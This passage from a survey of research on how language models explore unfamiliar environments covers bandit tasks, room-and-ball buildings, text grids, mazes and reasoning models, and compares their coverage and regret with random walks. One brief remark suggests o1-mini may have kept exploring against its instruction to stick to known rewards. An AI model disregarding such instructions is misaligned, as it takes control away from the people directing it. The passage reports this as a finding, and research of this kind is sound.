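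The third failure is called the "knowing-doing gap". The researchers told the largest model to write down the UCB rule, compute every arm's score from the history, and act on the scores. Its working identified the correct arm in 87% of rounds, but in those rounds it chose the greedy arm 58% of the time and the correct arm 21% of the time (the greedy share is 64% in the paper's introduction).

An action counts as greedy if it has the highest UCB score among the arms already tried, and as optimal if it has the highest score among all arms. These can differ only when the model has never tried the top-scoring arm. So the gap is the same greediness as before, rather than a general inability to follow instructions. The model still picks an arm it has already tried in rounds where it has just worked out that an untried arm should come next.

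A simple intervention supports this reading. When the software tried every arm once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as UCB in the remaining rounds. It could choose well among arms it had information about, but it didn't gather that information on its own.

The researchers also fine-tuned the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that led to high payouts. Regret fell for both. In the smallest, coverage of ten arms rose by 12 points, and with few repetitions in the history the share of copied actions dropped from 70% to 35%. With many repetitions the copying remained high. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried arm during training raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%. Ordinary rewards alone thus taught the model to explore somewhat more, and it took a direct payment for trying new arms to get most of them tried. (Other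 training on bandits has made agents greedier, so the effect depends on the method.)

### What reasoning models changed

Results from newer models have overturned part of this. Harris and Slivkins, who both worked on the button experiments, tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025). In one test, they gave a model a finished raw history for five arms and asked only which had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, and did worse when the history was longer or the leading arms were closer. GPT-5-mini got it right every time. Some of what looked like poor exploration in 2024 was therefore a failure to identify the best arm from the history. This also fits GPT-4's behaviour with the basic prompt, where it often pressed a button that wasn't in the lead.

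But even GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression in contextual versions of the problem with numerical rewards. On a text-based task where the true relation was not linear, the regression found the best action only 70% of the time but still beat every model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 with people and with the classical rules on complete bandits, in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They fitted a formula to each player's choices that weighs an arm's estimated reward, the uncertainty of that reward, and whether the player chose the arm last time. A positive weight on uncertainty means that the player favors uncertain arms, which indicates directed exploration, as in UCB. Choices that the formula can't predict count as random exploration.

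With two arms and fixed averages, more reasoning increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration. Over ten rounds this hardly affected regret, which differed between players by about the value of one wrong choice. Over 300 rounds, models with reasoning enabled came close to UCB. That is a real change from 2024, although two arms is an easier problem than five. A separate estimate also suggested that o3-mini reduces its exploration too quickly to keep up over a much longer run.

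Language models did less well with four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. An arm that was poor at round 50 may be the best at round 200, so an agent has to keep rechecking arms. People had the lowest regret. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning came closer to human regret than UCB did, but UCB is a weak baseline here because it assumes that averages stay fixed. The models showed almost no directed exploration.

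*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on two-armed bandits. When one arm was better, the models chose it 95% to 98% of the time, with little randomness in their output, and rarely checked the other. When both arms were equally good, they nearly always began with the one listed first and stayed there. After an unrewarded choice, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9%. This bias loses nothing while the arms are equal, but it would if the other arm became better.

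Prompt wording may also still matter. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a poor arm unless the prompt told them to explore. But its comparison with UCB and Thompson sampling used GPT-4, so it mostly confirms earlier findings.

### Choosing what to look at

In a bandit task, each choice both earns a reward and provides information, so it is hard to tell whether a bad choice came from poor exploration or from misreading the evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues designed a task that separates these two causes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without reward, and in each round the software blocks up to three buttons at random. The player then names the biased button.

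An exact calculation gives the best possible player a success rate of 67.8%. The 46 people who completed all their games averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers then split each player's shortfall in two by calculating how often an ideal reasoner would have named the right button from the evidence the player had collected. They attributed the gap between 67.8% and the ideal reasoner's rate to the player's sampling, and the gap between the ideal reasoner's rate and the player's own to the player's inference.

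Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at inference, but every model sampled worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 conditions. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the poor sampling. One model examined closely used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning in sampling rounds, against 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

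In this task the best rule is to press whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the biased one, so greediness doesn't explain this result. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, which is closer to the uniform-like failure of 2024. With extended reasoning, the button it pressed late in a 15-round game had on average a 61% probability of being the biased one, up from about 25%. The models were bad at choosing the most useful observation, which can mean varying their choices too much as well as too little.

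### When the options have names

Classical rules use only rewards, but a language model also reads the options' names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a bandit with three arms, which gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version the rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to identify the best one. The arms were named either with random strings or with misleading labels, "Lowest" for the best arm, "Intermediate" for the middle one and "Highest" for the worst. The table shows regret, where 1 means choosing the worst arm every time, and its range over three scenarios.

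| Player | Random names | Misleading rank labels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.79–1.00 |

When the arms had meaningless names, two of the three models did as well as UCB, which agrees with the other recent tests. Qwen3 and OLMo chose the worst arm most of the time when the names were misleading. Gemini was mostly not misled by the rank labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where the misleading names relied on general knowledge about what suits a customer.

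An agent that trusts a label reading "Highest" can reasonably choose that arm first. When the label is accurate, this beats UCB. Qwen3's regret with accurate rank labels was between 0.00 and 0.03. The mistake is never checking the label, since one try of each other arm would have shown that it was misleading. A warning in the prompt that names may mislead usually reduced regret in the misleading cases, as did a further instruction to explore, but both tended to increase regret when the names were accurate.

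The sign of the reward also affected exploration. The models explored considerably more when the three arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, even though subtracting 100 from every reward does not change which arm is best. This is probably because the models treat a positive reward as success and a negative one as failure, whatever the other arms might give. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are rough, but the swing from near 0 to near 1 is too large to be noise.

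The same associations become useful when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins used models to generate a short list of candidates, such as films for a viewer or titles for a scientific abstract, and a standard bandit algorithm could then choose among them by trial. The lists were much better than those from simple methods without a language model. Careful sampling alone can't find a good title among all possible strings of words, so exploration here relies mostly on the meaning of the options.

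## Can language models find hidden rewards in rooms and mazes?

Unlike in a bandit problem, an agent in a building has to walk to a room to learn what is there, and it may have to pass up something good on the way. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can explore a partially hidden state space of this kind. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024, did no better than a random walk, though this result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

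### Doors, balls and twenty episodes

The agent starts in one room of a building it has never seen. In "Treasure Rooms", the rooms form a 4 × 4, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 grid, and in the other environments they form a maze. Some rooms contain balls, each worth a fixed whole number of points from 1 to 10. At each step, the model reads a list of what is in the current room, for example a rosewood ball, a teal door and a cerulean door, and names one item. If it names a door, software moves the agent through it. If it names a ball, the agent picks up the ball and gets the points.

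Every room has its own combination of items, so the agent can always tell which room it is in. The software handles all movement within a room, so the model doesn't have to steer around walls. The rest of the map and the value of the balls are hidden.

Each model plays 20 episodes in the same building, with the same starting room, layout and balls each time. The prompt contains the full record of earlier episodes. An episode ends when the agent has picked up three balls or used up its door moves. The limit on door moves equals the distance from the start to the furthest room, so the agent can reach that room only if every door it opens brings it closer.

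Grams and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that it controls an agent in an unknown world, and ask it to explore and collect information that may help it get better at maximising the reward. They give it no strategy and no hint about where balls are likely to be. They call this instruction task-oriented exploration.

The three-ball rule can cut exploration short. In one example from the paper, the agent has eight door moves per episode. In its first episode it goes through three doors and picks up three balls worth 3, 2 and 3 points, and the episode ends with five door moves unused. An agent can therefore see more of the building if it leaves the nearby balls alone.

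### Splitting regret into two gaps

An agent that walks past balls to look at distant rooms will have a low score, so the score is a bad measure of exploration. Grams and colleagues replace it with a comparison of three quantities:

- R\* is the highest return possible in one episode, for a player who knows the whole building.
- Rσ is the return of an oracle, a program that reads the agent's history and makes the best possible use of it.
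- R is the return the agent actually got.

The agent's regret is R\* − R. Adding and subtracting Rσ splits it into two parts:

R\* − R = (R\* − Rσ) + (Rσ − R)

The first part, the exploration gap, is the amount by which the oracle falls short of R\*. The oracle makes no mistakes with the information it has, so if there is a shortfall, the agent must have failed to find something. The second part, the exploitation gap, is the reward that the agent could have collected using what was already in its record but didn't.

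Neither gap can be negative. A player with the whole map can always do at least as well as the oracle. The oracle can always do at least as well as the agent, because its history includes the episode that has just ended, and in a deterministic building it could repeat the agent's moves and get the same result.

To compute Rσ, the program has to choose which known balls to collect, and in what order, to get the highest total within the limit on moves. This is the orienteering problem. It is hard for large maps, but here the agent can collect only three balls, so the program tries all the combinations.

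The paper illustrates the split with a small made-up environment in which R\* is 15. The agent follows the best route it knows in one episode and takes a detour in the next.

| | Agent's return R | Oracle's return Rσ | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detour | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After the detour | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The detour showed the agent part of a route worth 12 and reduced the exploration gap from 6 to 3, although it also doubled regret, the usual measure of performance, from 6 to 12. The agent gave up 6 points in one episode for information worth 3 extra points in every later episode, so the detour raises its total score if more than two episodes remain.

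The same thing happened with real models. On the 5 × 5 grids, Llama 3.3 and o1-mini earned almost identical returns in the final episode, 10.3 and 10.2 points, but their exploration gaps were 0.27 and 0.05. The reported gaps are fractions of R\*, so a gap of 0.27 means that even perfect use of the record would miss 27% of the best possible return. A test based on points would have rated the two models as equals, although o1-mini had found nearly everything of value and Llama 3.3 hadn't.

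A simpler idea would be to use a language model as the oracle. Grams and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.3 and found that its returns were too unreliable to use as a measure. Finding the best route in a long record of past episodes was about as hard for the model as exploring.

### Few models beat the random walk

The researchers tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024. Seven were open models, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-mini, the only reasoning model. The baseline was a player that picks each door or ball at random. The table shows eight of these players, with their gaps at the end of the final episode and their coverage, which is the share of rooms visited over the whole test.

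| Player | Exploration gap, Treasure Rooms | Coverage, Treasure Rooms | Exploration gap, mazes | Coverage, mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.60 | 30% | 0.81 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.27 | 57% | 0.53 | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 54% | 0.39 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 58% | 0.45 | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 67% | 0.44 | 29% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.07 | 79% | 0.27 | 48% |
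| o1-mini | 0.06 | 88% | 0.24 | 57% |
| Random walk | 0.32 | 69% | 0.45 | 43% |

According to the researchers, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with a smaller gap than the random walk. The differences for GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 3.3 were too small to count. The five models with fewer than 30 billion parameters all had gaps between 0.38 and 0.60 in the Treasure Rooms, larger than the random walk's. Their choices must have led them back to places they had already seen.

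GPT-4o and Claude visited clearly fewer rooms than the random walk but ended with about the same gap. This is probably because an agent learns a ball's value only by picking it up, and the random walk often leaves a room without doing so, so it learns less per room.

The three-ball rule probably explains some of the difference in coverage too. In the final episode, the random walk earned about 3 points on average, while GPT-4o earned 11 and Claude 13. The random walk's low score means it seldom collected three balls, so it usually kept going until it ran out of door moves. A model that goes straight for three balls near the start ends the episode early and has less chance to see anything new.

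The comparison also depends on when the exploration gap is measured. Averaged over all 20 episodes rather than taken at the end, the gap was 0.49 for the random walk, 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Claude. The two models were therefore well ahead for much of the test, and then the random walk caught up. Claude reached 90% of its best oracle return after 12% of its moves, GPT-4o after 21% and the random walk after 51%. The models quickly found a decent set of balls and then mostly stopped finding better ones, while the random walk kept improving.

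This fits what Grams and colleagues saw in the records. The models went back to rooms they already knew, especially to areas where they had found high rewards early. The greedy models in the bandit experiments similarly settled on the best of the few arms they had tried.

The researchers also report redundancy, the share of recorded moves that repeat an earlier move from the same room. In the Treasure Rooms, it ranged from 86% to 95% across models. These figures are hard to interpret because the random walk had 89%, and any agent that starts 20 times from the same room has to repeat many moves.

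### How well could a systematic explorer do?

The study has no systematic explorer as a baseline, but we can work out a minimum for one. Suppose that in each episode the agent walks to the nearest unvisited room and leaves the balls alone on the way. The shortest route there passes only through rooms it has already visited, so the agent can read the route from its record. The route also fits within the limit on door moves, because that limit is enough to reach even the furthest room.

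The agent needs to recognise which doors lead somewhere new. In the printed example, a door has the same colour on both sides, so a door whose colour has appeared in only one visited room leads to an unvisited room.

This explorer visits at least one new room per episode. A 4 × 4 grid has at most 16 rooms, and the agent starts in one of them, so 15 episodes are enough to visit every room. The explorer can use the last five episodes to try balls it passed. In practice it would need fewer than 15 episodes, since it could use leftover moves to go further.

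In these small grids, o1-mini covered 93% of the rooms, Gemini 1.5 Pro 88% and Mistral Large 83%. The random walk covered 79%, GPT-4o 61% and Claude 58%. Even the best model did slightly worse than a one-sentence rule, although it had all the information the rule requires. *Failing to Explore* (2026) later compared models, including reasoning models, with rules of a few lines on different tasks, and the rules again did better.

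### Larger grids and mazes

Most models covered a smaller share of the building when the building was larger.

| Player | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 59% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 71% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 76% |
| Random walk | 79% | 73% | 56% |

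Grams and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have trouble exploring over long horizons. The coverage figures support that, but the exploration gaps only partly support it. Mistral 7B's gap grew with the size of the grid, from 0.34 to 0.60 to 0.71. But o1-mini's gap was 0.08 on the smallest grids and 0.04 on the largest, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.37 to 0.26.

The two measures can differ because only three balls count. A missed room increases the gap only if it holds a ball that would make a better route than the best one already known. In a large grid, an agent can miss a quarter of the rooms, as o1-mini did, and still have found three balls that are nearly as good as any. So coverage better measures how thoroughly an agent explores, while the exploration gap better measures whether the rooms it missed matter.

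The mazes were harder on both measures. Their rewards are further apart, and a wrong turn early in an episode puts more of the map out of reach because the agent doesn't have enough moves to go back and try the other branch. Every model had lower coverage than in the Treasure Rooms. o1-mini and Mistral Large stayed ahead of the random walk, but their gaps rose to 0.24 and 0.27. Mistral 7B covered 12% of the rooms and collected nothing in its final episodes.

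Coverage and reward were again only loosely connected in the results for Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. It visited 25% of the maze rooms and the random walk visited 43%, yet their exploration gaps were almost the same (0.46 and 0.45). In the final episode, Gemma 2 earned 10.7 points and the random walk earned 0.8.

### Leaving the reward out of the prompt

On the 7 × 7 grids, the researchers compared the task-oriented prompt with two alternatives. One told the model to stick strictly to rewards it already knew. The other told it to explore new states and didn't mention a task. The researchers expected these two prompts to give rough lower and upper limits for how much each model would explore. The table shows the final exploration gap, with coverage in brackets.

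| Player | "Stick to known rewards" | Task-oriented exploration | Exploration with no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (22%) | 0.71 (26%) | 0.57 (35%) |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.64 (21%) | 0.44 (36%) | 0.03 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 (26%) | 0.26 (39%) | 0.06 (81%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 (24%) | 0.29 (55%) | 0.00 (87%) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.34 (38%) | 0.07 (65%) | 0.01 (91%) |
| o1-mini | 0.08 (63%) | 0.04 (76%) | 0.06 (82%) |
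| Random walk | 0.34 (56%) | 0.34 (56%) | 0.34 (56%) |

I think this is the most important table in the study, though the paper gives more prominence to the comparison with the random walk.

When the prompt did not mention rewards, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 39% to 81%, compared with 56% for the random walk. Claude found everything it needed for the best possible return. Gemma 2 27B, which had done worse than the random walk, nearly closed the gap.

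So these models could explore a 7 × 7 grid quite thoroughly, but they mostly didn't when the prompt explicitly asked them to explore but described exploration as a means to higher reward. They seem to have read the mention of reward as a request to collect some. The earlier result that a model plays bandits well once software has tried every arm for it also suggests that models have trouble deciding to look at something new while a known reward is available.

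Along with this improvement, GPT-4o's return in the final episode dropped from 12.2 points to 1.6, and Claude's from 12.3 to 6.0. If points counted in every episode, the best plan would be to explore first and then repeat the best route found. None of the three prompts included that instruction, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models could have judged when to switch.

Dropping the task did little to improve exploration by Mistral Large, which already explored well. Its exploration gap, averaged over all episodes, stayed at 0.12, while its final return fell from 13.0 to 3.5.

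The smallest models hardly responded to any of this. Mistral 7B still had a gap of 0.57 when the prompt asked only for exploration, so how a model of that size interprets the instruction doesn't fully explain the problem.

o1-mini is odd in a different way. It explored widely whatever the prompt said, and it covered 63% of the rooms even when told to stick to known rewards. In that condition its exploitation gap was 0.43, which means it left 43% of the best possible return uncollected although the information was in its record. Claude's exploitation gap under the same instruction was 0.00. Either o1-mini kept exploring against instructions or it had trouble working out the best route. In both cases, some of its good exploration score may come from a failure to settle on anything, rather than from a plan to search the building.

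### Do more capable models explore better?

Grams and colleagues compared each model's average exploration gap with its score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning. Models with higher scores had smaller gaps, and the regression slope was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). They add that when weaker models failed, they tended to stick to the same routes rather than wander aimlessly.

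Eleven models is a small sample for a claim about general ability, and any simple ranking of them has clear exceptions. GPT-4o and the open Llama 3.3 had similar gaps, and Mistral Large explored far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The prompt comparison also suggests that the trend is partly a threshold effect. With the task left out of the prompt, every model with at least 22 billion parameters, and every closed model, had a final gap of 0.11 or less, while the three smaller models had gaps between 0.26 and 0.57. Most of the variation among the larger and closed models in the main experiment may therefore reflect how they interpret the task-oriented prompt, whereas for the smaller models it may reflect whether they can follow their own record. The researchers note that agents produced more invalid actions and misread the past more often as the record grew. This probably affects weaker models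 more.

### Limits of the test

Splitting the shortfall into two gaps requires computing the best possible return, both for the whole environment and for the agent's record. This is easy with three balls and a known map, but nobody can do it for most games and almost all practical software tasks. Grams and colleagues suggest that an approximate oracle could be used instead, but its mistakes would add errors to the exploration gap, and they warn that an inconsistent oracle would make the results ambiguous.

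The buildings are also simple in ways that limit what we can conclude from a good score. Nothing is noisy, so an agent never needs to repeat a visit to a room or a pick-up to be sure of the result. The designers placed the balls at random and the door colours carry no information, so an agent can't infer what is in one room from what it saw in another. It can only keep track of where it has been and go elsewhere. The test therefore measures persistence and record-keeping well, but it reveals little about an agent's ability to form and check a hypothesis about a hidden state.

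Each open model had ten runs per environment, and each closed model had five. These are enough runs to distinguish o1-mini's 0.06 from the random walk's 0.32, but not Claude's 0.29 from GPT-4o's 0.30.

The models' age is a more serious limit on how far the results apply to current models. All date from 2023 or 2024, and the only reasoning model among them was a small early one. Newer models vary. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where an agent uncovers a hidden image piece by piece, Claude Fable 5 searched exhaustively with few repeat visits, while GPT-5.6 Terra had a revisit rate of 46% in one condition.

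### Can a weak model do the exploring?

Grams and colleagues conclude that exploration needs a strong model. A year earlier, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had concluded nearly the opposite in *WESE* (short for "weak exploration to strong exploitation"). They argued that exploring is the easier half of a task because it consists mostly of simple commands, such as going to a room and looking around. Using what is there takes a longer and more coherent sequence, such as putting a bowl in the sink, turning on the tap, waiting, and turning it off.

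Their system therefore uses a different model for each job. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters explores first, for up to 50 steps in the household tasks. It extracts facts from its observations and stores them as a network of objects and relations. The much larger text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 period, then does the task. Its prompt contains the stored facts directly connected to objects in the task description.

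The researchers tested this on household chores in ALFWorld, simple science experiments in ScienceWorld, and two sets of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. They also ran a version in which the large model did the exploring as well. These are the results for agents that write out a thought before acting:

| Benchmark | No separate exploration | Weak explorer | Strong explorer |
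|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success rate | 57% | 72% | 75% |
| ScienceWorld, average score out of 100 | 15.1 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| HotPotQA, success rate | 34% | 39% | 42% |
| FEVER, success rate | 63% | 68% | 70% |

On ALFWorld, the weak explorer produced a gain of 15 percentage points, compared with 18 for the strong one. The large model cost about $101 to run when the weak model explored, and $182 when it also did the exploring itself. On ScienceWorld, the weak explorer did better than the strong one.

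These numbers contradict the Treasure Rooms results less directly than the two conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues measured how often the second agent finished its task, not how much the first agent had found. The second agent can still look around while it works, so it can make up for much of what the first agent missed. In the Treasure Rooms, the oracle gets only what is in the record, so every missed ball that matters increases the gap.

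The environments also differ in how hard it is to reach new places. In ALFWorld, a single command takes the agent to a named place such as a countertop, and the explorer has up to 50 steps. In the Treasure Rooms, the agent may have to open a series of correct doors to reach one new room, with no moves to spare. Grams and colleagues themselves offer the explanation that hidden objects in household environments are easy to cover by exploring.

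Meaningful names probably help as well. An explorer looking for a knife can start with the kitchen drawers, and even a small model was trained on enough text about kitchens to do that. A name like "tangerine door" gives no hint of where the reward is. Harris and Slivkins likewise found language models useful for exploration when the options had meaningful descriptions.

Huang and colleagues also had no random explorer as a baseline, so their results can't separate the benefit of the small model's choices from the benefit of 50 extra steps of exploration. A player that opened cupboards at random might have helped nearly as much. And text-davinci-003 was strong only by the standards of its time, so replacing one explorer with the other may have made little difference because both were mediocre.

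*Look Before You Leap* (2026) ran a cleaner test in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a crafting game by changing only the explorer. Various models explored without being given a task, and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then tried to complete the tasks using what they had found. Bad exploration could leave Qwen3-4B with a lower success rate than no exploration. The quality of the explorer can therefore matter even in a household environment, at least when the agent doing the task is too weak to correct or ignore a poor record of what was found.

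## Do newer reasoning models cover unseen maps?

Since the Treasure Rooms experiments, researchers have tested many newer reasoning models on maps that appear piece by piece as the agent moves. OpenAI's GPT-5 uncovered nearly all of three unseen grids, but other reasoning models from the same year often uncovered less than random moves did. Models released in 2026 also vary widely in how much they uncover.

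### Three grids and a small window

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine models in text grids of 19 × 21 cells. Symbols mark the walls, the free cells, the agent and the cells it hasn't seen, which appear as question marks. Every move reveals the 5 × 5 window around the agent, and revealed cells stay visible. At each step, the model reads the current grid, the previous grid and its own coordinates, and answers with up, down, left or right. It can't write code or use tools.

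In the exploration task, the model has 400 steps to uncover every cell, which is generous. In an empty grid of this size, an agent that starts near a corner and sweeps back and forth in lanes five cells apart sees every cell in 78 moves.

The easy layout has a single barrier. The medium one has an S-shaped channel with shallow dead-end bays, and the hard one is a nearly symmetrical maze with many branches. Each model ran 13 times per layout without examples and 13 more times with five single-move examples in the prompt. The table shows the average share of cells revealed, first without examples and then with them.

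| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 89% / 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 63% / 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% / 100% | 99.5% / 99.9% | 59% / 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% / 38% | 42% / 46% | 43% / 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53% / 58% | 23% / 24% | 29% / 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 43% / 66% | 23% / 68% | 26% / 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40% / 61% | 17% / 44% | 21% / 38% |
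| Mistral Large | 30% / 37% | 29% / 40% | 29% / 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 41% | 16% / 19% | 16% / 21% |
| Random moves | 54% | 46% | 36% |

Llama's 16% coverage is even worse than it looks, because the agent's first window already shows 25 of the 399 cells, about 6%. Each move can reveal up to five more, so Llama could have reached 16% in as few as eight of its 400 moves.

### Moving up and right

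Sandfuchs and colleagues found that the models tended to move up and right, and that this tendency was strongest in the models that did worse than random moves. An agent that moves this way ends up in a corner with walls above and to its right, then repeats the same few moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred. On the easy grid, the trap is the upper right corner, where agents got stuck with 30% to 45% of the grid revealed. On the medium grid, agents can reach a trap sooner, where an obstacle meets the outer wall, and runs that ended there had revealed 16% to 25% of the grid. The hard grid has many such corners.

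Even a small bias toward one direction can keep an agent near a wall. Suppose an agent moves right four times as often as left. After it has reached a wall on its right, each extra column of distance from the wall is a quarter as likely as the one before. The agent will be five or more columns away in about one step out of a thousand, since (1/4)⁵ is roughly 0.001. If it moves right only twice as often as left, the figure is about 3%. An unbiased random walk gradually spreads over the open space. The real models are more complicated, because their choices depend on the grid they read, but this shows how an agent can explore less than random moves would, even when it has a map of the unexplored cells.

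The cause of the bias isn't clear. The sample answer in the printed prompt is "down", so the models weren't simply copying it. The harness probably makes the loops harder to escape because it supplies only two grids. A model that steps back and forth between the same cells reads almost the same text each time and has no record of the loop. Sandfuchs and colleagues left out the longer history on purpose because it had caused more looping and distraction. *MazeEval* (2025), another maze test for language models, instead prevents endless loops by limiting a model to ten visits per cell.

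The five examples often helped. QwQ-32B went from 23% to 68% on the medium grid. The examples show only one move in each direction and one collision with a wall, so they don't teach a search strategy. They may have helped mainly by weakening the models' habit of going right. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with examples on the hard grid, though with 13 runs this could be chance.

### Not all reasoning models do well

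According to Sandfuchs and colleagues, reasoning-tuned models reliably complete the navigation task, where the agent must reach a goal at a known position. They also conclude that a model's training and its thinking before it answers predict its ability better than its size does. The results support this for some of OpenAI's models but not for reasoning models in general.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, without examples, revealed less than random moves did on two of the three grids. Qwen3-235B, which can reason at length before answering, revealed about as much as random moves on the easy grid and much less on the other two. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, revealed less than random moves on all three grids without examples and more on all three with examples.

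The navigation results are similar. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B always reached the goal. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 reached it in 30% of runs on the easy and hard grids and never on the medium one, while Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B never reached it. Random moves succeeded 3% to 8% of the time.

GPT-5-mini always reached the goal on the easy and hard grids but failed in all 26 runs on the medium one. When its instructions were to explore that same medium grid, it uncovered 99% to 100% of it, so it could evidently find its way around the layout. The navigation instructions were to find the shortest path to the goal, which may have led the agent to keep trying a dead-end bay that seemed to lead there. If so, this resembles the Treasure Rooms result, where models explored much less when the prompt mentioned a reward.

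Sandfuchs and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven results. OpenAI's models may have seen related tasks in training, and the prompt may not have reliably switched on Qwen3's thinking mode. Both seem plausible. If the first is right, GPT-5's high coverage is weaker evidence that it can explore an unfamiliar kind of environment.

### The harness draws the map

The main limitation of this test is that software redraws the grid in the prompt at every step and marks which cells are still unknown, so the model never has to remember where it has been. It could rely on frontier exploration, moving one step at a time towards the nearest reachable cell next to a question mark.

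To follow this rule, a model still has to read a layout from rows of characters, and models sometimes get this wrong. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, while walking around a block of lava, miscounted its column and moved up too soon. Some of the low coverage scores may likewise come from misreading the grid.

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, tests what happens without the drawing. The agent knows the size of the maze and its starting cell, and it discovers walls by bumping into them. It has to find a key, open a treasure chest and leave through a gap in the outer wall. These are the success rates out of 100 runs for four small or inexpensive models, with the larger of the two step limits in the study:

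| Player | First set of 3 × 3 mazes, 70 steps | 4 × 4 mazes, 160 steps | 5 × 4 mazes with rivers and pits, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 79% | 39% | 1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 28% | 17% | 0% |
| Random moves | 24% | 9% | 3% |

In the 4 × 4 mazes, an agent that keeps a map and tests every unknown side of every cell needs at most about 115 steps, including the walks to collect the items. GPT-5 mini was allowed 160 steps and did no better than random moves. Yet the same model uncovered nearly all of two grids with 399 cells when the software drew the map for it. This suggests that the drawn map explains much of the difference, although the maze agent also can't see neighbouring cells and has to do things in the right order.

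Larger models did better. In a few runs on the 5 × 4 mazes, where rivers carry the agent and pits teleport it, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%. When Potapov had them write notes before each move, the rates rose to 60% and 70%, while the four smaller models scored zero.

GPT-5's full coverage of Sandfuchs's grids is compatible with the trials by Arghal and colleagues, where GPT-5.1-Thinking kept walking back over known ground in a foggy maze. An agent could waste 300 moves on Sandfuchs's grids and still uncover everything, and Sandfuchs doesn't report how many moves GPT-5 needed. Sandfuchs does report move counts for the navigation task, where GPT-5 took 26, 48 and 32 moves without examples, while the shortest routes were 26, 25 and 24. Some detours are expected without a map, so those numbers are good, but they don't rule out unnecessary backtracking.

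The study also used only three fixed layouts and one prompt. More runs on the same grid would make the averages more precise, but they wouldn't show how a model does on other maps.

### Uncovering a hidden digit

*MNIST-PRO* tests models from 2026 on a different kind of map, a picture of one or two handwritten digits. The picture is grey except for a small square window, which the agent can move up, down, left or right by half its width. The agent chooses when to stop and name the digit or digits. The limit is 36 steps for one digit and 78 for two. From any starting point, a back-and-forth sweep covers the whole picture in at most 29 moves for one digit and 55 for two.

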